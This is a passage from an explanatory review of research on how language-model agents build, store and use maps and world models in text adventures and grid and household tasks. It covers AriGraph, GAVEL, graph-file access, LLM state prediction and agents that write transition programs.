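Scores fell sharply at level 3. In English, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered about 89% of level 0 questions correctly but only about a quarter of level 3 questions. In every language, models that scored above 40% at level 0 scored less than half as high at level 3. GPT-4o scored 32.4% at level 3 in English but 93.3% at level 5. The level 5 score gives partial credit, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but models could evidently write down much of a scene that they couldn't navigate mentally.

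The level 3 average combines quite different tasks. GPT-4o scored 45.4% on converting a view into compass directions and 1.9% on questions where the observer rotated. Gemma-2-9B, a much smaller model, scored 36.7% on the rotation questions, so the low scores of some larger models may be partly due to the answer format the test expected. Qwen2.5-7B got 90% of one set of yes-or-no questions right in English and between 0% and 3% in most other languages, which looks more like defaulting to one answer than spatial reasoning.

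Asking for written reasoning helped some models and harmed others. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's level 3 score in English from 10.2% to 42.7% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 15.6 percentage points. At level 5, models asked to reason in writing often failed to follow the strict data format required for their graphs. The share of Mistral-7B's answers in a valid format fell from 70.4% to 7.3%. Automatic scoring counts an invalid answer as a failure even if the model understood the scene.

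Pan and colleagues also gave a sample of the questions to at least three native speakers of each language, who were not allowed to take notes. These speakers scored 0% at level 3 in all eight languages and averaged 41% at level 4. Pan and colleagues suggest that people and models share a limit on how much they can keep in mind from text alone. The human sample was very small, and skipped questions counted as wrong, so the 0% may partly reflect people giving up. Since people can have a mental model of a room and still do badly on these questions, low scores alone shouldn't be taken to show that language models lack one.

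### Exploring with and without a map

Two grid tests from 2026 are closer to playing Zork because the model discovers the layout as it moves. The tests differ in what keeps track of the map.

In *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026), software keeps the map while the model navigates a grid of 19×21 cells. Each move reveals the 5×5 area around the agent. The model then receives the updated map, with question marks for unknown cells, and chooses one of four directions. It is not allowed to write code or use tools. In trials with more old maps in the prompt, the models became confused and went in loops, so Sandfuchs and colleagues supplied only the current map and the previous one.

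The software also gives the model its location, which removes another source of error. In *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents*, Jiwatode, Fuchs and colleagues (2026) found that smaller Qwen3 models often had trouble identifying their own coordinates in simple video games, while larger ones with thinking switched on were more accurate. *Represented but Not Used* (2026), which uses a 5×5 grid, goes further by supplying a map in the prompt and instructing the model not to reconstruct one from the dialogue.

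Sandfuchs and colleagues tested nine models. Those trained for reasoning reliably reached the goal in all three layouts, though by longer routes than necessary. Conventional instruction-following models were inconsistent. Some tended to move up or right and went in circles when an obstacle blocked that direction. Every model had an accurate map of what it had seen so far, so these failures must come from reading the map or choosing the move.

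*Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) left the mapping to the model. At each cell, the agent learns only which moves are possible and whether the cell contains a task. It can complete some tasks only after completing others elsewhere, so it often has to find a task, leave to meet its requirements and come back. The tasks have arbitrary symbols for names, which prevents a model from relying on general knowledge, such as the fact that a pasta recipe needs sauce.

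The researchers tested 13 models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every task, which would be very hard without some usable record of where things were. Claude Opus 4.6 is the successor to the model that scored only about 75 points in Zork I, so an inability to build maps from text seems unlikely to have been the main reason for that low score. The comparison is imperfect because a grid is more regular than Zork's underground passages, and in a grid you can always go back the way you came.

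To analyse the less successful runs, Park and colleagues defined which moves count as errors. At any moment there are useful places to go, either unvisited cells at the edge of the known area or known cells with a task that is ready to complete. A move that brings the agent closer to none of them is an error. With several such places, though, an agent could wander between them forever while always approaching one. The researchers therefore also compute a score for the moves since the agent last made progress:

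$$S = \big(|E| - |V| + 1\big) + \sum_{e \in E} \max(m(e) - 2,\, 0) + \sum_{v \in V} \max(m(v) - 2,\, 0).$$

Here $V$ is the set of cells the agent has visited since then, $E$ is the set of connections it has used between them, and $m$ counts how often it has used each one. The first term counts closed loops, and the two sums count uses beyond the second. The agent can walk down a corridor and back without a penalty, but a third trip along the same stretch raises $S$. When there is more than one useful place to go, any move that raises $S$ is an error.

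An error counts as an exploration error if the agent should have been looking for new cells, as an exploitation error if it should have been completing a known task, and as both if either would have been useful. Exploration errors predicted the models' success rates far better than exploitation errors did. A linear fit using the logarithm of the exploration error explained 94.7% of the variation in success rate, compared with 0.6% for exploitation errors. This is partly due to the task, because an agent that never finds a required cell cannot finish, however well it uses the cells it knows.

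The measure detects wasted moves but not their cause. An agent may walk down the same corridor a third time because it has a poor strategy or because it has forgotten its earlier visits. Park and colleagues therefore also gave the models an explicit record of visited cells, unvisited neighbours, obstacles and known tasks. Both kinds of error decreased, so at least some of the wandering came from poor record-keeping. AriGraph addresses the same problem by storing an agent's observations in a graph.

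## AriGraph: giving the model a graph to write to and read from

In an online discussion of the Zork study by Tsai and colleagues in July 2025, one programmer objected that ChatGPT had to keep the whole map in its chat history. The commenter proposed giving the model tools to add objects and relations to a graph, look things up in it, and find a path between two places. They predicted that a model with such tools would reproduce the map that Tsai and colleagues had drawn by hand. Another programmer suggested giving the model a plain notepad and deleting the conversation after every move, so that it could rely only on its notes. A third doubted that models need any of this, since attention should be able to find the same information in the history after suitable training.

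### Mapping three locations in Zork

In Zork I, a player at the location Behind House can climb west through a window into the Kitchen, and a passage leads west from there to the Living Room. Suppose the scaffold gives the model four tools: `add` stores a triplet, `replace` swaps an old triplet for a new one, `look_up` returns everything stored about a place or object, and `path` finds a route. In the trip below, the model closes the window after climbing through it but doesn't record the change.

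| Who acts | What happens |
|---|---|
| Model | Opens the window, goes west and reads the description of the Kitchen. Calls `add(Behind House, west leads to, Kitchen)`. |
| Software | Stores the triplet. Also stores the reverse, *Kitchen, east leads to, Behind House*, and marks it as unconfirmed. |
| Model | Closes the window, goes west again and calls `add(Kitchen, west leads to, Living Room)`. |
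| Software | Stores the triplet and an unconfirmed reverse, *Living Room, east leads to, Kitchen*. |
| Model | Decides to go back outside and calls `path(Living Room, Behind House)`. |
| Software | Searches the graph and returns "east, east", with a warning that both moves are unconfirmed. |
| Model | Goes east and arrives in the Kitchen. Calls `add(Living Room, east leads to, Kitchen)`. |
| Software | Removes the "unconfirmed" mark from that triplet. |
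| Model | Goes east again, but the game refuses because the window is closed. Calls `replace` to change the relation to *east leads, through the open window, to*, and then `add(window, is, closed)`. |
| Software | Makes both changes. |

To find the path, the software lists every place one move from the Living Room, then every place two moves away, and so on until it reaches Behind House. This search always finds a route if the graph contains one. ChatGPT did worst on questions like this, which required finding a two-step route that the walkthrough had not followed.

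To make this correction, the model has to understand why the move failed, and no search routine can do that for it. If the model just deleted the edge from the Kitchen to Behind House, the map would show no way out through the window even after someone reopened it. Triplets also have no natural place for a condition, so the model has put "through the open window" into the name of the relation. A later call to `look_up(Kitchen)` will return those words, but the path search won't use them unless a programmer writes a rule for them.

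Software can catch some mistakes by itself. ChatGPT put both the Troll Room and East of Chasm directly north of the Cellar. A program that allows only one destination per exit would have rejected the second room and made the model check. The program could not have caught an error that leaves the graph consistent, such as giving one name to two maze rooms with the same description.

### How AriGraph builds and searches its graph

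A year before that discussion, Anokhin, Semenov and colleagues (2024), in *AriGraph*, had already tested a similar design, which the AI conference IJCAI published in 2025. AriGraph is the memory, and the agent that uses it is called Ariadne. The memory has four parts:

$$G = (V_s, E_s, V_e, E_e).$$

The semantic nodes $V_s$ are objects and places, and the semantic edges $E_s$ are the relations between them. Together they form an ordinary knowledge graph. Each episodic node in $V_e$ holds the full text of what the agent observed at one step, and each episodic edge in $E_e$ links that text to all the triplets that came from it. Strictly speaking, an episodic edge isn't an edge, because it joins a node to other edges. The names come from psychology, where semantic memory holds facts and episodic memory holds events. Keeping the full text alongside the triplets lets the agent go back to details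 they left out, such as the exact instructions in a recipe.

After every action, Ariadne updates the graph as follows:

1. The LLM reads the new observation and writes down triplets.
2. The software fetches all stored triplets that involve the same objects.
3. The LLM compares old and new triplets and lists the old ones that are out of date.
4. The software deletes those and adds the new ones.
5. The software saves the full text and links it to its triplets.

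In one example from the prompts in the extended version of *AriGraph* (2024), the player picks up a broom, so *broom, is in, inventory* replaces the triplets *kitchen, contains, broom* and *broom, is on, floor*. The prompt instructs the LLM to keep an old triplet whenever it is unsure, which protects useful facts but also leaves some false ones in the graph.

The agent retrieves facts by starting with a query, such as the name of an object. A small separate network, Contriever, turns the query and every triplet into lists of numbers, and the software returns the triplets whose numbers are most similar to the query's. The objects in those triplets become new queries, and the search continues to a set depth. Because the search matches by similarity of meaning, a query for "grill" can find *bbq, used for, grilling* even if no edge joins "grill" to "grilling".

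The episodic search then uses these triplets to find the most relevant past observations. If observation $i$ produced $N_i$ triplets and the first search returned $n_i$ of them, its relevance is

$$\mathrm{rel}(v_e^i) = \frac{n_i}{\max(N_i, 1)}\,\log\big(\max(N_i, 1)\big).$$

The fraction gives higher scores to observations that are mostly about the query, and the logarithm gives higher scores to those that contain more information. With natural logarithms, an observation scores 0.92 if four of its ten triplets are returned, 0.69 if both of its two triplets are returned, and 0.37 if four of its forty are returned. An observation with a single triplet always scores zero, because log 1 = 0, even if that triplet is the fact the agent needs.

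Ariadne puts the results into a prompt with its goal, its plan and its most recent observations. The LLM updates the plan in one call, then in another gives a reason for the next action and chooses it. The agent can choose "go to" followed by the name of a place it knows, as well as the game's commands, and the software works out the route from the spatial relations in the graph. When the plan calls for exploration, the software also lists the exits the agent has seen but not yet used. Programmers wrote the rules for recognising which triplets describe exits and places, so the LLM does not supply the whole structure of the map.

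AriGraph stores spatial relations as triplets such as *hall, east of, kitchen*. This form suits a house with a regular floor plan. In Zork, going back the way you came may not work, so it would be safer to record that *going east from the kitchen leads to the hall*, which doesn't imply that going west from the hall leads back to the kitchen.

### Treasure, cooking and cleaning

Anokhin and colleagues tested Ariadne on three kinds of game built in TextWorld, a system for creating text adventures, rather than on Zork. In Treasure Hunt, each locker holds a key and a note about where to find the next one, and the last key opens a golden locker. The basic version has 12 rooms and 4 keys, the hard version 16 rooms and 5 keys, and the hardest 36 rooms and 7 keys, with extra objects in every room as distractions. In Cooking, the agent has to find a recipe, collect the ingredients and prepare them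 correctly, and a single mistake ends the game. In Cleaning, it has to return 11 misplaced items to the right places in a nine-room house. The limit was 60 steps in Cooking and 150 in the other games.

All the agents in the main comparison used the same version of GPT-4, from January 2024, and the same modules for planning and choosing actions. Only the memory differed:

- **Full history** puts every past observation and action in the prompt.
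- **Summary** keeps a running summary instead.
- **RAG** (retrieval-augmented generation) fetches the past observations most similar to the current situation and plan.
- **Simulacra** also takes into account how recent and important each memory is, and adds the model's reflections on them.
- **Reflexion** plays the same game several times and writes notes for itself after each failure.

The table gives the share of available points, where 1 means the agent completed the game. A dash means Anokhin and colleagues report no score.

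| Memory | Cleaning | Cooking | Cooking, hard | Treasure Hunt, 12 rooms | Treasure Hunt, 16 rooms | Treasure Hunt, 36 rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 0.05 | 0.18 | – | 0.47 | – | – |
| Summary | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.17 | – |
| RAG | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 | – |
| Simulacra | 0.70 | 0.30 | – | 0.40 | – | – |
| Reflexion | 0.27 | 1.00 | – | 0.93 | – | – |
| AriGraph | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
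| AriGraph without episodic memory | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.67 | – |
| AriGraph with LLaMA-3-70B | 0.50 | 0.67 | – | 0.47 | – | – |

The full-history result is the most informative because that agent's prompt contained everything Ariadne used to build its graph. By step 150 the prompt was about 14,000 tokens long, well within what this version of GPT-4 could read, and Ariadne's prompts were less than half as long. Yet the full-history agent earned fewer than half of the treasure-hunt points. So GPT-4 could extract the facts from each observation as it arrived, but made poor use of the same facts when they were scattered through a long history.

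This supports the commenter who wanted tools, at least for a model from early 2024. The reply that attention can do the same work as tools with enough training may fit newer models better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every task in Park and colleagues' grid test, even though they had to do the mapping themselves.

Deleting outdated facts seems to matter as much as storing new ones. In Cleaning, Ariadne scored higher without its episodic memory, probably because the saved texts still described objects in places it had already moved them from. The full-history baseline also keeps these outdated descriptions, and it scored close to zero. In Cooking, where the recipe never changes and its exact wording matters, removing the episodic memory cut the score by more than a third.

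The results also depend heavily on the model, because the graph can only be as good as the triplets the model puts into it. With LLaMA-3-70B, a weaker model, the same graph and software scored no higher on Treasure Hunt than GPT-4 did with its full history.

Ariadne scored 0.65 on the hardest version of Cooking, which adds closed doors and limits what the player can carry. It also did better than earlier reinforcement-learning agents on a simpler set of cooking games, although the researchers had adapted the instructions and the games were not quite identical.

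### What the comparison leaves open

Each agent had five attempts at each game, and the scores are averages of the best three. Under this rule, an agent that completes a game on 60% of its attempts has a 68% chance of a perfect score, so a score of 1.00 doesn't mean that Ariadne was reliable. The rule doesn't explain why Ariadne came first, though, because all the LLM agents benefited from it.

The game also gave the agents a list of valid actions at every step. A Zork player has to work out which commands the game will accept, and such a list would give away many of the puzzles. The instructions for Cooking explained which appliance to use for each kind of preparation. These are reasonable choices for a test of memory, but they make it hard to predict how well Ariadne would play Zork.

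The comparison also tests more than stored facts, because AriGraph's memory supplies the "go to" command and the list of unexplored exits, which a baseline without a graph cannot compute. When Anokhin and colleagues switched off the list, the scores fell to 0.87 on Treasure Hunt and Cooking and 0.76 on Cleaning, so it accounts for only a small part of the advantage. They report no similar test for "go to", so its contribution is unknown.

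Reflexion's scores show that text notes can also work well, although it had the considerable advantage of having played the same game before. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-based Agent Memory*, treat a plain list of notes as a very simple graph. On that view, a memory's usefulness depends on which relations it makes explicit and what the software can do with them.

We also don't know how accurate Ariadne's graphs were. Anokhin and colleagues measured how fast the graphs grew, which levelled off once the agent knew its surroundings. They didn't compare the graphs with the true state of the game, because the LLM can express the same fact in many ways. That does make objects and their properties hard to check, but the connections between 12 rooms would have been easy. The evidence that Ariadne had a good map is therefore indirect and comes from how well it played.

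Ariadne beat the average human player on all three games, but this compares its three best runs with every completed human session. Volunteers averaged 0.96 on the basic Treasure Hunt, 0.32 on Cooking and 0.59 on Cleaning. The three best human plays scored 1.00 on every game, including Cleaning, where Ariadne scored 0.79. The researchers' decision to exclude unfinished sessions works against Ariadne, because it probably raised the human average, since people who give up tend to have few points.

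Another test used NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels. An existing agent called NetPlay normally receives a description of everything it has explored on the current level, so the game effectively gives it a perfect memory of that level. Anokhin and colleagues limited the description to the current room or corridor and tested whether AriGraph could make up for the missing information.

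| Agent (GPT-4o, three runs each) | Average score | Dungeon levels completed |
|---|---|---|
| NetPlay, whole explored level | 675 | 7.3 |
| Ariadne, current room only | 593 | 6.3 |
| NetPlay, current room only | 342 | 3.7 |

Ariadne recovered about three-quarters of the points that NetPlay lost. This is suggestive at best, because each agent had only three runs and Ariadne's scores had a standard deviation of 203 points. The two agents also differ in more than their memory, so the graph may not explain the whole difference.

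### A graph that predicts what actions do

AriGraph records how things are and can predict the result of a series of moves between rooms, but it has no rules for what other actions change, so it falls short of a full world model.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, add such rules for household robots. Their graph contains the rooms, the objects and the robot, and records whether things are open, switched on, cooked, washed or dried. The robot has nine actions, such as grasping, opening and going to a place. Each action $a$ has preconditions $\mathrm{pre}_a$, which say when it is possible, and effects $\mathrm{eff}_a$, which say how it changes the graph $G$:

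$$f(G, a) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{eff}_a(G) & \text{if } \mathrm{pre}_a(G) \text{ holds} \\ \bot & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The symbol $\bot$ means that the action is impossible. The LLM writes a complete plan, and the software runs it on the graph before the robot acts. Suppose the plan for moving a potato from the fridge to the table is "grasp the potato, put it on the table". The first action fails because the potato is inside a closed fridge. The rules imply the missing steps, so the software inserts them. In the repaired plan, the robot goes to the fridge and opens it before grasping the potato, goes to the table before putting the potato down, and goes back at the end to close the fridge. The software returns the plan to the LLM only when the rules don't determine how to fix it.

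Wang and colleagues measured how much repairs and feedback each helped on 100 long tasks in simulated homes. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with two small models.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out the model's plan as written | 21.8 | 41.2 |
| Report errors to the model and let it try again | 55.4 | 76.4 |
| Repair the plan from the graph, without asking the model again | 67.7 | 76.2 |
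| Repair first, then ask the model about what remains | 88.8 | 91.8 |

Repairs alone did at least as well as feedback, with one call to the model instead of about three. But a further test, with 500 instructions of two to five tasks each, showed that the graph isn't enough on its own. A planner that derived its actions only from the difference between the current graph and the desired one completed 60.2% of the instructions. The 199 it failed were exactly those that required an appliance, because comparing two graphs doesn't reveal, for example, that dishwashers wash plates. GAVEL, which gets that kind of knowledge from the LLM, completed 92.6%.

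The graph also handles partial observability differently from AriGraph. For each object the robot hasn't seen, it stores a probability for every room the object might be in. If the robot searches the kitchen and doesn't find the cup, the software rules out the kitchen and raises the probabilities of the other rooms. It uses these probabilities to order the tasks efficiently, and revises the order after each one. In a separate check, the room rated most likely was correct only 47% of the time, which is why it helps to keep the alternatives. The saving was modest: the robot travelled 5.4% less than with a version that assumed the most likely room and fixed the order in advance.

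Better models still needed the graph. On 100 of the multi-task instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 24.6% alone and 99.2% with GAVEL, and Claude Sonnet 5 completed 38.6% alone and 99.4% with it. Planning took almost exactly as long with the graph as without it, so these models can rarely have had to plan a second time. Their plans must have had the right outline, with errors in details that the rules could fix.

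The models had to write the whole plan in one attempt, with no chance to see an action fail and respond to it. An agent that acts one step at a time would notice that the fridge was closed. The models' low scores without GAVEL therefore don't show that they fail to understand kitchens.

GAVEL also receives much more help than Ariadne. Programmers wrote the action rules, and the robot starts with the layout of the rooms. The rules in the graph describe the same nine actions as the simulator, and the tests ignore physical difficulties such as whether the arm can reach an object. Some of these rules would fail in a real kitchen. People supplied most of the explicit world model, so GAVEL's results are evidence of how well LLMs work with such a model, not of whether they can build one.

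### Ready-made tools or raw files

The commenter's proposal assumed that a programmer would define the graph tools. A model that can write code could instead read the graph directly and write its own tools. *Knowledge Graphs as Files* (Bai, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared these options on questions about three large graphs of Amazon products, scientific papers and biomedical facts. The agent did not build these graphs, so the study covers only how it reads them.

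One request was for papers from the University of the Balearic Islands on improving data quality. The graph lists 66 researchers there, but the ready-made tool for finding neighbours returned at most 20 at a time, and the agent that used it never found the right paper. An agent with access to the files wrote a Python program that collected all 236 papers by the 66 researchers and kept those that were also among the 86 papers on data quality.

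The table gives results on 710 questions for the same model, GPT-6 Luna. "First answer right" is the percentage of questions for which the agent's top answer was correct. "Found in top 20" is the average percentage of correct answers that appeared among the agent's first 20 answers.

| Access to the graph | First answer right | Found in top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Files, with Python | 75.2 | 78.0 |
| Ready-made tools, called from Python | 74.2 | 79.4 |
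| Ready-made tools only | 72.8 | 79.5 |
| Files, with text search and shell commands but no Python | 68.3 | 69.5 |
| Files, with a single Python program per question | 69.0 | 70.8 |
| Files with Python, but no relations between nodes | 44.2 | 52.6 |

Python with files beat the ready-made tools by 2.4 points on first answers, or about 17 questions, but was slightly worse at placing correct answers in the top 20. Bai and colleagues ran each setting once, so differences this small could be due to chance. The advantage was nine points on 100 questions for which both agents with ready-made tools had to look up many neighbours.

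The larger differences in the table have other causes. Removing the relations between nodes lowered accuracy by 31 points. Allowing only one program per question lowered it by six points, because the agent could no longer correct its code after seeing the results. The choice of model also mattered more than the choice of tools. On the full set of 7,108 questions, replacing GPT-6 Luna with the stronger GPT-6 Astra raised the share of correct first answers from 71.5% to 82.1% with the same files and software.

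A limit of 20 neighbours would hardly matter for a map of Zork, since no location has that many exits. Ready-made tools would probably be enough for finding routes. Code would be more useful for questions nobody had planned for, such as which rooms within five moves of the trophy case contain a light source.

### When a model misreads a correct record

Everything so far assumes that the model can use what the software gives it. Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *State Design Matters*, tested this by describing the same situation in different formats to open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. One task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The starting position can be written as a sentence ("Peg A has disks 2, 1, and 0"), a dictionary (`"A": [2,1,0], "B": [], "C": []`) or a matrix in which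 −1 stands for an empty space.

The largest model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 0.67 out of 1 with sentences, 0.27 with the dictionary and 0.22 with the matrix. Some models tried to move disks from empty pegs or mistook −1 for a disk. But DeepSeek-R1-14B improved from 0.33 to 0.45 with the dictionary. Wong and colleagues conclude that structured formats mainly help models trained heavily on code or structured data. That conclusion may be too strong, because none of the improvements from the dictionary was statistically significant, while two of the declines were.

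Another experiment distinguishes a model's ability to write a record from its ability to use one. Three models played the Tower of Hanoi with the full history, the model's own short summary, or an exact description of the current position from the simulator.

| Model | Full history | Own summary | Exact position |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
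| LLaVA-Phi3-3.8B | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

DeepSeek and Llama gained more points from replacing the history with a summary than they lost to flaws in their own summaries. LLaVA-Phi3, the smallest model, could not use even a perfect record. DeepSeek was still far from solving a three-disk puzzle every time when given the exact position, so its remaining errors must come from choosing moves.

Wong and colleagues also let models sketch the situation in text characters before acting. This was the most effective spatial aid they tried, mainly because drawing it made the model reason through the layout step by step. If the same holds for graphs, a model may benefit from writing its own triplets even when software could extract them equally well.

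These models are small or fairly old, and GPT-6 Luna evidently has no trouble with structured files. Still, the results suggest that a weak score with a graph may mean only that the model would have done better with the same facts in plain sentences. AriGraph's triplets are short phrases in ordinary English, which may have helped.

### A crank that changes another room

The most direct evidence against the commenter's prediction comes from a private text adventure. *Text Adventure Benchmarks Revisited* (Derek James, June 2026) describes how agents based on models up to Claude Opus 4.8 did in a dungeon James had designed, with ten rooms and eight portable objects. To get through its first central puzzle, the player has to find a handle, fit it to a crank and turn it. This rotates a separate room in the middle of the dungeon that has only two openings. The player can enter or leave that room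 only where an opening lines up with a neighbouring room's doorway. A diagram on the wall beside the crank shows in green which sides are open.

James's scaffold was more elaborate than the one proposed for Zork. It stored a map and gave it to the model at every step, and it kept an inventory that the model could check. It also forced the model to form hypotheses, predict what each action would show, act, observe what changed and revise the hypotheses.

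The agents still failed to solve the puzzle by understanding it, though some got through the rotating room by luck. Many assumed that the crank changed the exits of the room they were standing in, or thought the diagram itself was the puzzle. Those that connected the crank with the rotating room usually misread the diagram. Green for south meant that the rotating room now opened towards its southern neighbour, but they expected a new exit leading south from where they were. They were also poor at turning the crank and then walking around to see what had changed. Asking the model to view the dungeon from outside, as an all-knowing observer, didn't help much.

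An accurate map doesn't solve this problem. Suppose an AriGraph agent has stored *rotating room, has exit, north* and then turns the crank. Its next observation describes the crank room, so nothing in it contradicts the stored triplet, and the false exit stays in the graph. When the agent returns to the rotating room, it can replace the triplet with a correct one, but the semantic graph still won't contain the reason the exit changed. To plan ahead, the agent needs a rule that turning the crank moves both openings round by a certain amount. GAVEL's graph can hold such rules, but people write them in advance, whereas James's agents had to discover this one.

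A single informal test is limited evidence. James's post doesn't report the number of trials, success rates or results for human players, and he designed the game, built the scaffold and judged the failures himself. The puzzle may also be confusing, since a green mark at the south of a diagram in one room refers to the side of another room that the player can't see. Testing ten people on the same text would show how much of the difficulty comes from the wording. One advantage of the test is that the game is private, so the models can't have read a solution during training, as they may have for Zork.

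James suspects that models are generally bad at linking a cause to an effect in another place or at a later time, perhaps because training texts contain few worked examples of such problems. His test is too narrow to show this, because it covers only one mechanism and the agents made at least two different mistakes with it. They either missed the connection or saw it and misread the diagram. Telling the agents in the game what the crank does would help separate these mistakes. If they then got through reliably, their difficulty would be discovering the rule rather than applying it.

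His report does count against the idea that a model needs only a good map and a path search. A search over stored exits can find only routes that existed when the agent last looked. To find a route that begins with turning the crank, the software would have to compute how turning it changes the exits, and that rule is easier to write as a few lines of code than as a set of triplets.

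## Writing the world model as a program

James's agents lacked a rule for how the crank changes the exits of the rotating room. A language model could either predict the new exits itself every time the crank turns or write a program that computes them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as the difference between simulating the world and building a simulation for later use.

### Predicting the next state directly

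*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) tested direct prediction with GPT-4 on 31 text games about everyday and scientific tasks. GPT-4 received a list of every object and its properties, an action, the rules of the game and one or two example transitions from another game. It had to write out the next state.

The researchers separated the direct effect of an action from what the environment does afterwards. If the player turns on a sink, the direct effect is that the sink is on, and the environment then fills the cup standing in it. With $c$ for the rules and other context, $s_t$ for the state and $a_t$ for the action, the two steps are

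$$s^{\mathrm{act}}_{t+1} = F_{\mathrm{act}}(c, s_t, a_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = F_{\mathrm{env}}(c, s^{\mathrm{act}}_{t+1}).$$

The table gives GPT-4's accuracy in percent with rules written by people.

| What GPT-4 had to predict | Something changes | Nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the action | 77.1 | 77.5 |
| What the environment then does | 38.6 | 73.8 |
| Both in one step | 59.9 | 63.5 |

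GPT-4 often failed to predict changes that the player's action didn't cause. The combined figure is higher than the figure for these environment changes alone, probably because in many cases only the action changed anything. Errors were most common for properties that require arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge, such as temperature or a camera's aperture.

Accuracy was also low when nothing changed, since GPT-4 had to copy out the whole state and had many chances to make a mistake. When GPT-4 had to output only the differences, its accuracy rose to 92.3% on environment steps where nothing changed but fell to 22.2% on steps where something did. Four of the researchers tried the task on five of GPT-4's worst games and averaged 80%, compared with 49% for GPT-4. The task was therefore feasible, but choosing games where GPT-4 did badly exaggerates the gap.

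Errors compound here as they did with the cups, so at 59.9% accuracy per step, the chance of ten correct steps in a row would be below 1%.

Newer models predict better, at least in regular worlds. In *From Word to World* (2025), three examples in the prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on a set of simulated science experiments from 57% to 73%. Open models trained on recorded transitions reached 98% there and 99% in a simulated household. In a simulated online shop, where a page can contain almost anything, models prompted with examples reached only the mid-50s. In an easier test from *R-WoM* (2025), models that operate a computer picked the true next screen from two candidates more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

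Even small errors would add up over a long simulation, whereas a program with the right rule applies it as reliably on the fiftieth step as on the first. The program also takes so little compute to run that a search routine can try thousands of moves without calling the language model again.

### Write, test, repair, plan

Most systems that write programs of this kind use some version of the following loop:

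1. The model reads the rules, if there are any, and a record of transitions. Each transition consists of a state, an action and the state that followed.
2. The model writes a transition function, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state.
3. Software runs the function on the recorded transitions and compares its predictions with what happened.
4. If any prediction is wrong, the software shows the model the mismatch, and the model repairs the code. This continues until every test passes or the budget runs out.
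5. A search routine tries sequences of actions in the program and chooses one that reaches the goal.

Suppose an agent starts in a hall with a key on a table and a locked door leading north to a study. The state records which room the agent is in, whether it has the key and whether the door is locked. The model's first version is:

```
next_state(state, action):
    if action == "take key" and state.room == hall:
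        state.has_key = true
    if action == "unlock door":
        state.locked = false
    if action == "go north" and state.room == hall
            and not state.locked:
        state.room = study
    return state
```

The agent has recorded five transitions, all starting in the hall.

| State before | Action | What happened | What the program predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key, locked | go north | Nothing | Nothing |
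| No key, locked | unlock door | Nothing | **Door unlocked** |
| No key, locked | take key | Agent has key | Agent has key |
| Key, locked | unlock door | Door unlocked | Door unlocked |
| Key, unlocked | go north | Agent in study | Agent in study |

The program predicts four of the five transitions correctly, so its transition accuracy is 0.8. The failed prediction shows that unlocking needs a further condition, and the language model changes the line to `if action == "unlock door" and state.has_key`. A search using the first version would have returned "unlock door, go north", which fails in the real house. With the repaired version, the search returns "take key, unlock door, go north".

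The repaired program passes all five tests but may still be wrong. It lets an agent with the key unlock the door from any room in the house, and no recorded transition contradicts this. A program that ignored the key and opened the door on the second attempt would also pass, because the first recorded attempt failed and the second succeeded. To rule out that program, the agent would have to try the lock twice without the key.

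### Planning models that people correct

The rules can also be written in PDDL, the planning domain definition language, a standard notation that lists each action's preconditions and effects. GAVEL's action rules had the same structure, but programmers wrote them. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote PDDL rules for 41 actions from short English descriptions. The actions came from a household robot, a delivery problem called Logistics and a tyre-changing problem.

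Experts found 59 errors in the rules, which contained over 400 separate conditions, effects and parameters. GPT-3.5-Turbo made more than 350 errors on the same task. Of the 59 errors, three were syntax errors and 56 were factual, such as a missing precondition. The experts then described the factual errors in plain English, and GPT-4 corrected them all after 59 messages.

For 27 household tasks and 21 delivery tasks, Guan and colleagues used the corrected rules in two ways. In the first, a conventional planning program searched for a plan. In the second, GPT-4 wrote the plan, and software checked it against the rules and reported mistakes up to eight times.

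| Who plans | Household | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4, with its plans checked against the rules | 48% | 33% |
| Conventional planner, using the rules | 95% | 100% |

GPT-4 was thus much better at describing what actions do than at putting them in order. Even when the software identified the precondition its plan had failed to meet, GPT-4 often produced the same plan again. But the 95% figure depends on human correction, and the planner's few failures came from GPT-4's mistakes in translating the goals.

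The rules also left out some knowledge that GPT-4 used in planning. The conventional planner sometimes included possible but odd actions, such as putting a knife on a toaster, which GPT-4 rarely did. GPT-4's plans also followed instructions about task order that the PDDL conditions could not express.

### An agent that learns the rules by acting

In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024), the agent collects its own transitions. It writes a Python program to explain what it has observed, and the program must also be optimistic, meaning that some plan in it leads to a reward. If the agent has only ever found the door locked, a program in which the door never opens fits everything it has seen and gives it no reason to try anything else. An optimistic program has to include a way through, such as using the key, which the agent can then test.

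On grid worlds and household planning tasks, WorldCoder needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning and less computation than agents that call the LLM at every step. It could also transfer its knowledge to a new environment by editing its code. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (2026) reports that a later agent, TheoryCoder-2, learned from still less experience by forming reusable abstractions.

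### The same model with and without a simulator

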